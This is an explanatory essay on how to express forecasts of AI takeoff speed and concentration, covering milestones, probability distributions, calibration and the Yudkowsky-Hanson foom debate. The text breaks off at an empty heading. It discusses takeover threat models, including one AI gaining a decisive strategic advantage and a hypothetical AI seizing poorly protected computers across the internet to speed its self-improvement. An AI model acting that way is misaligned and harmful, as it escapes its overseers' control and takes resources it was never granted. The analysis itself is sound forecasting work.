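# How to state forecasts of AI takeoff speed: single scenarios and distributions of outcomes

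## What a takeoff forecast says and the forms it can take

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual reason for expecting one is a feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, start from Good's remark and distinguish three loops: AI can improve its own software, the design of the chips it runs on, or the production of those chips.

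The length of the period matters because it is the time people have to react. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) explains that in a slow takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, see what goes wrong and bring governments in. In a fast one, they need to finish their safety methods beforehand, without trial and error on the actual systems. The period may also start soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world will probably arrive during 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

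### Speed and concentration

A takeoff forecast has to cover both how long the takeoff lasts (speed) and whether a single project or AI outgrows the rest of the world or many advance more or less together (concentration).

People often conflate a hard takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage. A hard takeoff, or "foom", lasts from days to a couple of years and is driven by AI improving itself. A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead that an AI holds and that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, describes how an AI that leaps ahead in a hard takeoff soon holds such an advantage. As the paper's title indicates, the advantage can also come without a hard takeoff.

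A takeoff can also be fast and widely shared. For example, ten companies might reach each new level of ability within weeks of one another and go from human level to far beyond it in eight months. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives an economic reason to expect some sharing even if one country leads in AI. That country would have plenty of AI to do cognitive work, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are elsewhere, and competing AI companies would sell their services to businesses there. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories. The resulting robots would be in Germany, and it would be very hard to keep other countries from learning how they work.

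In the same analysis, simple growth arithmetic produces the reverse case, a slower takeoff with one winner. Suppose that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Output after t years is then Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. As an invented example, suppose a leading country has 60% of world output and everyone else, acting as one bloc, has 40%, with no trade or copying between them. By the time the leader has doubled its output, the others have grown by only half, and the leader's share is 67%. When the leader has grown tenfold, its share is 86%, and at a hundredfold it is 98%. A smaller k makes this take longer but doesn't change the shares at each stage, so one country can come to dominate without a sudden leap. The process can't be arbitrarily slow, however, since Forethought notes that output would eventually have to double every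 couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. Copying could also undo the effect entirely, which is the objection Forethought finds most convincing.

Speed is still related to how concentrated power becomes. Training a new model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years, so a takeoff that runs on software alone could be the most sudden kind. Davidson and colleagues expect such a takeoff to leave power with whoever owns the chips and the algorithms. A takeoff that needs new factories and robots would be slower and would spread power across the industrial economy. This is only a tendency, so a forecaster who believes in it should still forecast speed and concentration separately.

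### Speed and arrival dates

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, not of how fast AI advances afterwards. Fully automated programming might arrive in 2027 and superintelligence only in 2040, or both might arrive in the spring of 2045. Lifland and colleagues give timelines in both their 2027 forecast and their estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

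The same group also forecasts takeoff speed. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that it will take less than a year to get from an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff to superintelligence, and a 60% chance that it will take less than three years. Confidence can also differ between forecasts of speed and forecasts of arrival dates. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote there that he trusted the group's model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, and that he didn't trust it very much on arrival dates.

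The start date of a takeoff still affects its speed, because the number of chips and researchers available to drive it depends on when it begins. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* therefore assumes a start date, March 2027, and estimates the length of the takeoff from there.

### Start and end milestones

A takeoff speed means nothing until the forecaster names the two events it is measured between. Discussing timelines in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "different people are talking about different things." Mowshowitz's endpoints include an AI with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice.

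This problem goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a blog. People in the field still treat their exchange as the classic one. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from".

Bostrom's measure, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, is the real-world time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts the clock earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, and stops it when AI could do all of them. Davidson then moved the milestones and gave the odds again, both times assuming that AI reaches the 100% mark in the economy by 2100:

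| Clock runs from 20% to 100% of | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| cognitive tasks in the world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| tasks in AI research and development | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Both rows describe the same expected future. Davidson thinks that AI will take over AI research before it takes over the economy at large, so the period in the second row starts earlier, before the resulting speed-up is under way. The length of Davidson's takeoff changes again with other milestones. Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that matches human professionals at every cognitive task to superintelligence would take less than a year. Going from AI that actually does 20% of economic tasks to AI that does over 95% would take around ten years, compared with about three when the measure is what AI could do. The ten-year figure assumes AI that does what people intend.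 Even then, firms would adopt it slowly, threatened workers would resist it, and people would hesitate to hand over decisions.

Paul Christiano, who took up the gradualist side of the argument after Hanson, defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output rather than by levels of AI ability. According to Astral Codex Ten, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. By this test, a takeoff can be slow even if AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in three months, as long as weaker AI has already driven a four-year doubling of world output. Someone who defines speed by the time between those two levels could expect exactly the same events and call the takeoff fast.

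Takeoff forecasts are more useful when their milestones are exact. AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. That gap would be hard to measure, but a forecaster who uses the definition has at least committed to a specific threshold.

### Four forms of forecast

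People state takeoff forecasts in four main forms. An invented example of each:

- One predicted outcome: "Takeoff will last about eight months, and one company will come out ahead of everybody else."
- One detailed scenario, which is a story of one specific way events could go: "In March a company automates its programming, in June a rival government steals the model, and by December the AI has left every human researcher behind."
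- Several contrasting scenarios: "Either one company pulls away within a year, or a dozen move together for five, or a shortage of chips stretches the whole thing to twenty."
- A distribution, which spreads probabilities over all the outcomes considered so that they add up to 100%: "There is a 30% chance of a takeoff under a year, a 40% chance of one to five years and a 30% chance of something longer."

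Of these forms, only a distribution has to include probabilities. A prediction of a single outcome can be worded the same way whether the forecaster is 99% or 35% confident in it. A scenario can be given with or without a probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read example, describes its story as a best guess and also as one of many possible futures.

A set of scenarios without probabilities shows which outcomes its author thinks are worth distinguishing, but not how likely each one is. For example, the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares five views of takeoff in a table, with separate columns for a sudden lead in AI and for a single winner. The row for Kokotajlo has "No" in the first of these columns and "Yes" in the second. According to a comment under the table, this combination is unstable because a project that dominated the world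 could probably gain a large lead in AI soon afterwards.

### One distribution, several summaries

Let the clock run from fully automated programming to superintelligence, and let a forecaster give these invented probabilities:

| Length of takeoff | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% | 30% |
| 1–2 years | 20% | 50% |
| 2–5 years | 20% | 70% |
| 5–10 years | 15% | 85% |
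| Over 10 years | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the most probable outcome. Here it is a takeoff of under a year, which has a 70% chance of being wrong. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, which here is two years. One reader can therefore report that the forecaster thinks a takeoff of under a year is most likely, while another reports that the forecaster gives even odds of a takeoff longer than two years, and both are right. *AI 2027* took the year in its title from a mode, its authors' most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI. Their medians were somewhat later.

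The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides the range into bands, even when the underlying beliefs stay the same. If the forecaster merges the second and third bands, the new band of one to five years has 40%, and "under a year" falls to second place. With only three bands (under one year, one to ten, and over ten), the middle one has 55%.

Dividing each probability by the width of its band only partly solves the problem, because the result depends on how width is measured. Measured in years, the first band is the densest, with 30% in one year against 20% in the next. But it is also natural to measure durations in doublings, so that the step from one year to two is as wide as the step from five to ten. There are more than eight doublings between a day and a year, so on that scale the first band holds less than 4% per doubling, and the densest band is one to two years, with 20% in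 one doubling. The median is two years on either scale.

Percentiles show the spread of a forecast. The takeoff has a 30% chance of being shorter than the 30th percentile, which is one year in the table. The 70th percentile is five years, so one to five years is a 40% range. An 80% range would run from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The 10th is about four months, if the probability is spread evenly across the first year. The 90th is more than ten years, but the table doesn't give an exact figure because the forecaster hasn't said how the probability is spread beyond ten years.

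Real forecasts can have a shape similar to that of the invented table. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, gives a median of two years from automated programming to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years, "or maybe a bit more". The 80th percentile in the invented table is a little over eight years.

Lifland also warns there against subtracting one median arrival date from another to estimate the length of a takeoff. At the time, Lifland's median dates for automated programming and for AI that beats top experts were about three years apart, but the median for the interval was about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because the forecasts have long tails, meaning small chances of very long delays. Suppose the wait for automated programming is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 12 years, and the step from there to AI that beats top experts has two chances in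 three of taking 1 year and one chance in three of taking 10, regardless of the wait. The nine equally likely combinations total 3, 3, 5, 5, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 22 years, with a median of 12. Subtracting the median wait of 4 years gives 8 years for the step, but the step's median is 1 year.

The table has no entry for concentration, and a full forecast would need one for each band. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that a single project wins if takeoff lasts under a year, and a 20% chance if it lasts longer. A fast takeoff with one winner then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and a longer one with one winner has 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. The total chance that one project wins is 32%, and anyone who prepared only for the fast version would overlook nearly half of it.

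Whether to believe such numbers depends on the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 30% probability, about 30% of them come true. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too extreme, so that claims given 95% come true perhaps 75% of the time, and 80% ranges contain the true value only half the time. If the table is right, a forecaster who says a takeoff of under a year is nearly certain is overconfident, even if takeoff ends up lasting eight months. A takeoff of eight years would not refute the table, which gives that band 15%, but it would favour a forecaster who had given it 40%. Takeoff will happen at most once, so evidence about anyone's calibration has to come from other questions.

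## The case for predicting one rapid, concentrated takeoff

In the 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AI would foom and that a single system would end up far ahead of the rest of the world, but he offered no growth curve. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the exchange, he writes that sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls make the course of a takeoff impossible to calculate, so he sticks to "qualitative predictions".

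Such a prediction can still be confident. A novice playing chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the grandmaster's moves but can be nearly certain of losing. Yudkowsky thinks takeoff is similar, in that events could unfold in many ways but most of them include a foom.

### Fizzle or foom

His main reason is that progress accelerates when a process of improvement starts to improve itself. He compares this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially. At 5% a year, $100 earns $500 over a century in the first case and about $13,000 in the second.

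Human research already compounds, since people use their discoveries to make more discoveries, but the brains doing the research stay the same. An AI that rewrites its own thinking also improves the researcher, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be steeper than the exponential growth people are used to. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then start running on the computers. Each doubling now also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into three years. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd for the growth curve to keep its old shape, though he doesn't expect it to follow this example literally.

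Yudkowsky concludes that self-improvement should either peter out quickly or foom. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he calls the "soft-takeoff keyhole". His later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) expresses this with a number borrowed from nuclear physics, k, which is how many further units of improvement each unit allows the AI to find. If k is 0.8, the gains total five times the first one, and progress stops. If k is 1.2, the fiftieth gain is over 7,000 times the first. Steady, moderate growth requires k to stay very close to 1 while the AI's design and hardware change.

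The same report includes an obvious counterexample. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, so it has apparently stayed in the keyhole. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this argument to Hanson, and answers that people have never been able to reinvest their gains in bigger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms, whereas an AI could. That is a good reason to doubt that the old k will carry over, but it doesn't establish that the new k will be far above 1.

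The speed also depends on the delay between one gain and the next. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor with k at 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because some of the neutrons that sustained the reaction were released late. With the same k and no such delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky uses the example to warn that people may have no time to react, but it also implies that, with the same k, an AI that only has to rewrite its software would take off far faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

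### Permitted and prohibited outcomes

Yudkowsky's method is to imagine several specific futures and ask of each whether his understanding of AI permits or prohibits it. He thinks a forecaster should rarely feel forced to a conclusion, because the future is hard to predict. In 2008 he permitted three courses of events:

- Programmers who don't really understand intelligence build an AI that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself up to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence operates, and then shoots up to superintelligence. Yudkowsky saw this as the main way to get a dangerous AI.
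- Programmers with partial understanding push an AI upwards fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. It can't improve itself, and extra hardware doesn't help it much. He thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree.
- Programmers with deep understanding build an AI that can prove its changes to itself are safe. The proofs slow it down and the understanding speeds it up. He saw no other way to get an AI that reliably does what people want.

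He ruled out an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. He also ruled out one that its programmers push smoothly past the smartest humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. Smooth progress well beyond the best humans would therefore refute his prediction, although smooth progress up to ordinary human ability would not.

Finally, Yudkowsky ruled out the future he thought Hanson expected, though he warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson. In that future, many specialised AIs trade skills and knowledge, improve together, and spread the gains through the world economy. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead instead. Human skills draw on the whole mind, so he thought an AI that could do biology research as people do it could learn many other jobs too, much as an economy that can make toasters can usually make light bulbs.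 He also thought differently built AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned, because each would store even a simple concept, such as an apple, in its own internal language. Improvements to their code would be just as hard to transfer, so each AI's gains would compound inside that AI. By the time AIs understood one another's designs well enough to trade improvements, he thought, they would be able to do AI research themselves, and the foom would already be under way.

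Yudkowsky based the point about trade on the AI field of 2008, where nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program, and he left it to others to argue that this would change. Even if he was right, the argument explains only why an AI would keep its gains to itself. For one AI to win, its rivals also have to be too far behind to catch up. If the runner-up is three weeks behind, a one-week foom is over before the runner-up starts, but in a two-year foom the two are practically level. His prediction of a single winner therefore depends on his prediction of speed and on how closely matched the leading projects are.

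He also considered what would follow if he was wrong and many AIs took off together. The outcome could still be dangerous, because humans would be left out. Human neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and nobody can upgrade them, so in an economy of fast minds humans would be like "a country that no one can invest in".

### Three arguments that fit on a T-shirt

Yudkowsky checks his arguments by trying to shorten them until they would fit on a T-shirt. If a shortened argument still makes some sense, it probably doesn't depend on many details all being true. He gives three such arguments and thinks any one of them could be enough for a foom even if the other two are wrong.

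The first is recursion: if computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research?

The second is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains and only about four times as large, yet humans are vastly more capable. Small changes in design around that level thus seem to bring large gains. Yudkowsky himself calls this only a light suggestion. The two lineages have been separate long enough to accumulate many changes, so the gap may be the sum of many steps. The inference also might not apply to minds that programmers build.

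The third argument is that an AI could gain hardware very quickly. Human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over badly protected computers across the internet, or rents them legally. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement runs on all the new machines. A reader of the original post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (Yudkowsky, 2008), objected that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours and twice as large as other dolphins', yet aren't much more powerful than other dolphins. The objection has some merit, but Yudkowsky had already said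 that hardware wouldn't help a stupid program, and he was describing an AI that was already slowly improving itself.

A foom is more probable if there are several independent routes to it than if there is only one. These three aren't fully independent, because the second and third both rely on comparing human brains with those of other primates, and both are weaker if that comparison is a poor guide to AI. Hanson objected to the general shape of the forecast, which reminded him of "hockey-stick" business plans, where flat sales suddenly shoot upwards.

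### The antiprediction

Yudkowsky also argues that a very short takeoff shouldn't seem surprising, using what he calls an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but only denies a narrow set of outcomes. His example is a man who rated his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he would either win or not. Telling him that he won't win may sound like a strong prediction, but it only denies one combination out of millions. Similarly, "aliens won't have a sense of humour" rules out only a small fraction of possible minds.

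Yudkowsky then applies the idea to takeoff. A 2 GHz processor performs two billion operations a second, one after another. That is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations in a week and about 6 × 10¹⁸ in a century, which he rounds to 10¹⁹. He calls the range between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ a narrow target, so an AI that fooms at all should take less than a week or more than a century.

The widest scale he mentions runs from the Planck time, a unit of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds that physicists use for the smallest scales, to the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. That is a span of about 61 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The range from a week to a century covers only about 3.7 of them, or 6%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, a takeoff of between a week and a century is indeed improbable.

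But 34 of the 61 orders of magnitude are shorter than a single operation of the processor. More than half of the probability goes to takeoffs that end before the computer has done anything. Other scales give very different results:

| Scale on which all equal stretches are equally likely | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude, Planck time to age of universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
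| Orders of magnitude, one operation to age of universe | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Orders of magnitude, one hour to 1,000 years | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| Years, from 0 to 1,000 | 0.002% | 10% | 90% |

In the third row, the "narrow" range is the most likely outcome. A lottery has a right way to count outcomes because the machine that draws the balls makes every combination equally likely. Forecasters have no comparable basis for counting lengths of takeoff. They have to choose the scale, and choosing well requires knowing something about how takeoff works, such as how long it takes to train a model. The antiprediction was supposed to need hardly any such knowledge. Yudkowsky himself called it "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

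In 2012 a reader also pointed out that the argument supports "less than a week or more than a century", and that choosing the first takes further evidence. Yudkowsky's post contains a reply of sorts, which is that an AI that needs more than a century will be "trumped" by one that needs less. This is plausible if AIs vary a lot in how fast they can improve. If ten AIs each have an independent 30% chance of being fast, the chance that at least one is fast is 97%. But if a shared factor, such as the supply of chips or the difficulty of the research, determines their speed, either all ten are fast or none is, and the chance stays at 30%.

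Yudkowsky's position never depended on a foom of less than a week, however. Later in the debate he wrote that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Two years is about 10¹⁷ operations, in the middle of the range that is unlikely according to the antiprediction. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult "but hardly unheard-of". At that speed, the forecast of a single winner depends on secrecy as well as the AI's ability to improve itself.

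Yudkowsky attached no probability to any of this in the chapters where he set out the method. To judge how strong a prediction was, he asked himself what he thought he knew and why, whether he worried about having to write an excuse later, and how indignant he would be if events didn't match his analysis. The first question is useful to any forecaster. The other two measure how convinced he was, not how often he is right when he feels that way.

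### A near-certain endpoint and an uncertain path

By 2021 Yudkowsky was distinguishing more sharply between what he was nearly sure of and what he wasn't. In a written discussion that September with the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, he said that an AI that becomes capable enough will, with high probability, go on to strong superintelligence. He thought the threshold was not very far above human level, and possibly below it. He said the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely reach superintelligence if he ran at high speed, had access to his own source code, and could try out changes on copies of himself.

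The two men divided takeoff into a slide, an edge and a fall. During the slide, AI gets better as people give it more computing power and training. Past the edge is the fall, when AI can reach superintelligence on its own. Yudkowsky didn't expect the fall to take years. He could imagine the slide lasting months or even a couple of years, but said he couldn't determine its length from his understanding of AI. He also accepted that strange, half-capable AIs might affect the world for an extended period first. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, had already advanced faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

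This makes the forecast easier to defend but less informative about speed. Suppose the slide takes two years and the fall takes a week. This is a one-week foom if measured from the edge, but a two-year takeoff if measured from when AI first speeds up research. Yudkowsky raised this problem about the opposing view, saying that after a sudden disaster a gradualist could claim the slide had begun back in 2011.

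Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the distinction to a different endpoint in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The heading of their online *Resources for Introduction* indicates that the book's introduction is about hard calls and easy calls. In another supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that an outcome is an easy call when almost all pathways lead to it. The book includes a story of how one AI destroys humanity, which they present as an illustration set as early as possible. They add that ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing.

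"Almost all pathways" raises the same difficulty as the lengths of takeoff, because someone has to decide how to count. Authors can write a hundred stories that end in ruin and a hundred that don't without showing how probable ruin is. Stories help more when they reveal a common cause that would operate on very different routes. Yudkowsky's keyhole argument is an attempt to supply such a cause for takeoff speed. The book's easy call concerns extinction, though, which could also follow a ten-year takeoff, so someone could accept that call completely and still have no view on takeoff speed.

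### A sudden takeoff without self-improvement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a more recent defence of foom, Steven Byrnes expects AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He thinks this would happen even if the AI did nothing to improve itself, whereas Yudkowsky's argument relies mainly on self-improvement.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that resembles the one in the human brain, not from large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting human text and power today's chatbots. As evidence that such an algorithm exists and is fairly simple, he points out that the instructions for building a brain fit into our small genome, and that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same unmodified brain design. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes guesses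 that once researchers do, a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, and even train one from scratch.

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks most of the hard work comes before a brain-like AI does anything impressive. In his view, LLMs became useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, and until it did so well, LLMs would outperform it and few people would pay attention. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, he says, and getting it far beyond that took little more. He estimates that going from a brain-like AI's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In his reading, *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. *AI 2027* also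 forecasts a fast takeoff, but only because it assumes that huge numbers of AI researchers will do all that work quickly.

Byrnes also expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage, and thinks moderately gradual progress wouldn't prevent it. He argues that even if less intelligent AIs had already spread around the world for several years, a much smarter one could outbid or crush them. If progress came in three or five steps, he argues, at least one would still be large enough to give an AI that advantage.

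The main reply, in a comment beneath the essay, is that a weak version of the new algorithm will come before the strong one. People will combine the weak version with LLMs, train it on human data and run it in huge data centres while it is still inefficient. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core doesn't guarantee fast progress either. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research to reach their current abilities. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

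Byrnes asked gradualists what would hold progress back after the new AI first becomes impressive. The commenter answered that early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, and that making them as efficient as the brain would take a while. Byrnes replied that he would not count any period in which the new AI could do only what LLMs can already do. Another participant compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. AI progress could jump in the same way, but this seems less likely if researchers can use the early pieces, as they have with most AI methods so far.

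The jump will also be smaller if LLMs can do more by the time someone finds the new algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain research tools in the same category as programming software.

The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. The commenter expects a takeoff of roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, while Byrnes expects zero to two years. They also measure takeoff from different starting points. Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI would probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025. If it arrives in 2040 and becomes superintelligent within a year, he will have predicted the jump correctly, but someone who measured from when LLMs could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work might still record a takeoff of more than a decade.

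## The case for giving that takeoff a small probability

In 2008 Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented change and risk, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the odds that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson put at less than 1%. His estimate is consistent with supporting that work, because a small chance of an enormous harm can still justify trying to prevent it. He based the estimate mainly on how earlier tools, companies and economies had grown.

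### A company with self-improving tools

Hanson's opening posts in his debate with Yudkowsky describe an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a whole set improves quickly because the tools help improve one another. Hanson thought such bursts usually end soon, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. UberTool asks investors for millions to take one set of tools through such a burst. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why it should seem more reasonable when a small team of AIs carries it out.

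Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to think better, including about how to improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had early insight into the most powerful invention of his century and a skilled team working on tools that improve tools, though he never suggested that the team might take over the world. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

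Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was far too weak. Most of the work of writing or inventing happens in the brain, where a word processor can't help. If Engelbart overestimated the effort lost to the typewriter by a factor of ten, a hoped-for gain of 20% would be only 2%. Engelbart's team also relied mostly on progress made by others. If a group makes 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. An AI that did the thinking itself could bring far more of the process inside the feedback loop.

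This explains well why we can learn little about AI from Engelbart's failure, but it also sets a demanding condition for a foom. If an AI project spends half its time waiting for chips and experiments, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its pace. Engelbart's failure is also weak evidence about the odds, since even someone who gave him a 10% chance of success would have expected him to fail.

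### Earlier jumps in growth

Hanson preferred what Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call the outside view, which is judging a case by how similar cases turned out instead of imagining step by step how it will unfold. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) he counted perhaps four times when a much faster kind of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

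Past jumps in the growth rate were huge. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson wrote that the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million during two million years of hunting and gathering, which is fewer than nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. He put each new era's growth at between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008). A 250-fold jump from the hunting rate gives a doubling about every 900 years, and a further 60-fold jump gives one about every 15, which is roughly the industrial rate. Another jump in the same range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In the blog post, Hanson estimated a week to a month, after a transition lasting a few years at most.

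Hanson was therefore describing rapid change. A world economy that goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month, within a few years, might even count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. But he thought it improbable that one AI would get far ahead of everyone else. He was also less sure of the next jump than his readers may have thought. The magazine printed that he expected a discontinuity "more dramatic" than those of farming and industry. Hanson called this "a bit too boldly" put, since his last draft had said only that one "may follow" and might be just as dramatic.

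He expected many winners because the first movers' advantage seemed to have shrunk with each jump. The first form of life apparently eliminated every rival. Britain started the industrial revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe as a whole gained more on the rest of the world. Hanson suggested three reasons:

- A head start lasts for some fraction of a doubling time, and fewer generations now fit into a doubling time, so the leaders have less opportunity to outbreed the others.
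- People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its owners displacing everybody else.
- Economies depend on one another over larger areas, so a leader's gains also benefit its suppliers and customers.

The first reason may not apply to AI, because a company can copy software in minutes. Hanson admitted that this reason was sensitive to generation times and relied more on the other two. A reader of the post challenged the second reason, pointing out that rivals can easily work out how a farm or factory operates, whereas an AI company can keep its code on its own servers. During the debate Hanson listed over a dozen influences on how far a winner pulls ahead, including leaks, shared standards and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve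 itself.

He also rejected the extrapolation. He thought the growth jumps were a pattern in results that might not hold if the causes changed, for example if AI took over the research. Hanson himself gave a 25–50% chance that the series wouldn't continue roughly as before. Given his odds on a single sudden winner, Hanson must have expected the series to break in some other way in nearly all of those cases.

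### Testing theories on familiar cases

Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method. He argued that theories are easy to invent, so people should test them where evidence is plentiful before applying them where it is scarce. For example, someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. On AI, he trusted the economics of growth, which hundreds of researchers had checked against data for decades, more than concepts Yudkowsky had worked out for himself.

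Yudkowsky asked how someone following this rule would have forecast the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas they could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to forecast it decently. Yudkowsky also replied that several theories can fit the same past. For example, the steady improvement of chips could depend on the passage of time, on rising investment or on how much thinking researchers do. These explanations imply much the same history up to now but very different futures once computers do the research.

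In Hanson's own model, machines join the workforce and productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that these machines became cheaper and more numerous but never faster than people. Speed matters because a hundred times as many researchers can't do in one year what the original team could do in a hundred years. Hanson answered that the simplest growth models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity, and that a more detailed model could treat research differently.

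Hanson's rule is a good reason to distrust any precise speed that Yudkowsky's theory implies. But Hanson was also applying a theory far from where anyone had tested it, since economists tested their growth models on economies with human workers. The lack of testing on both sides supports wide uncertainty more than a probability below 1%.

### The hockey-stick argument

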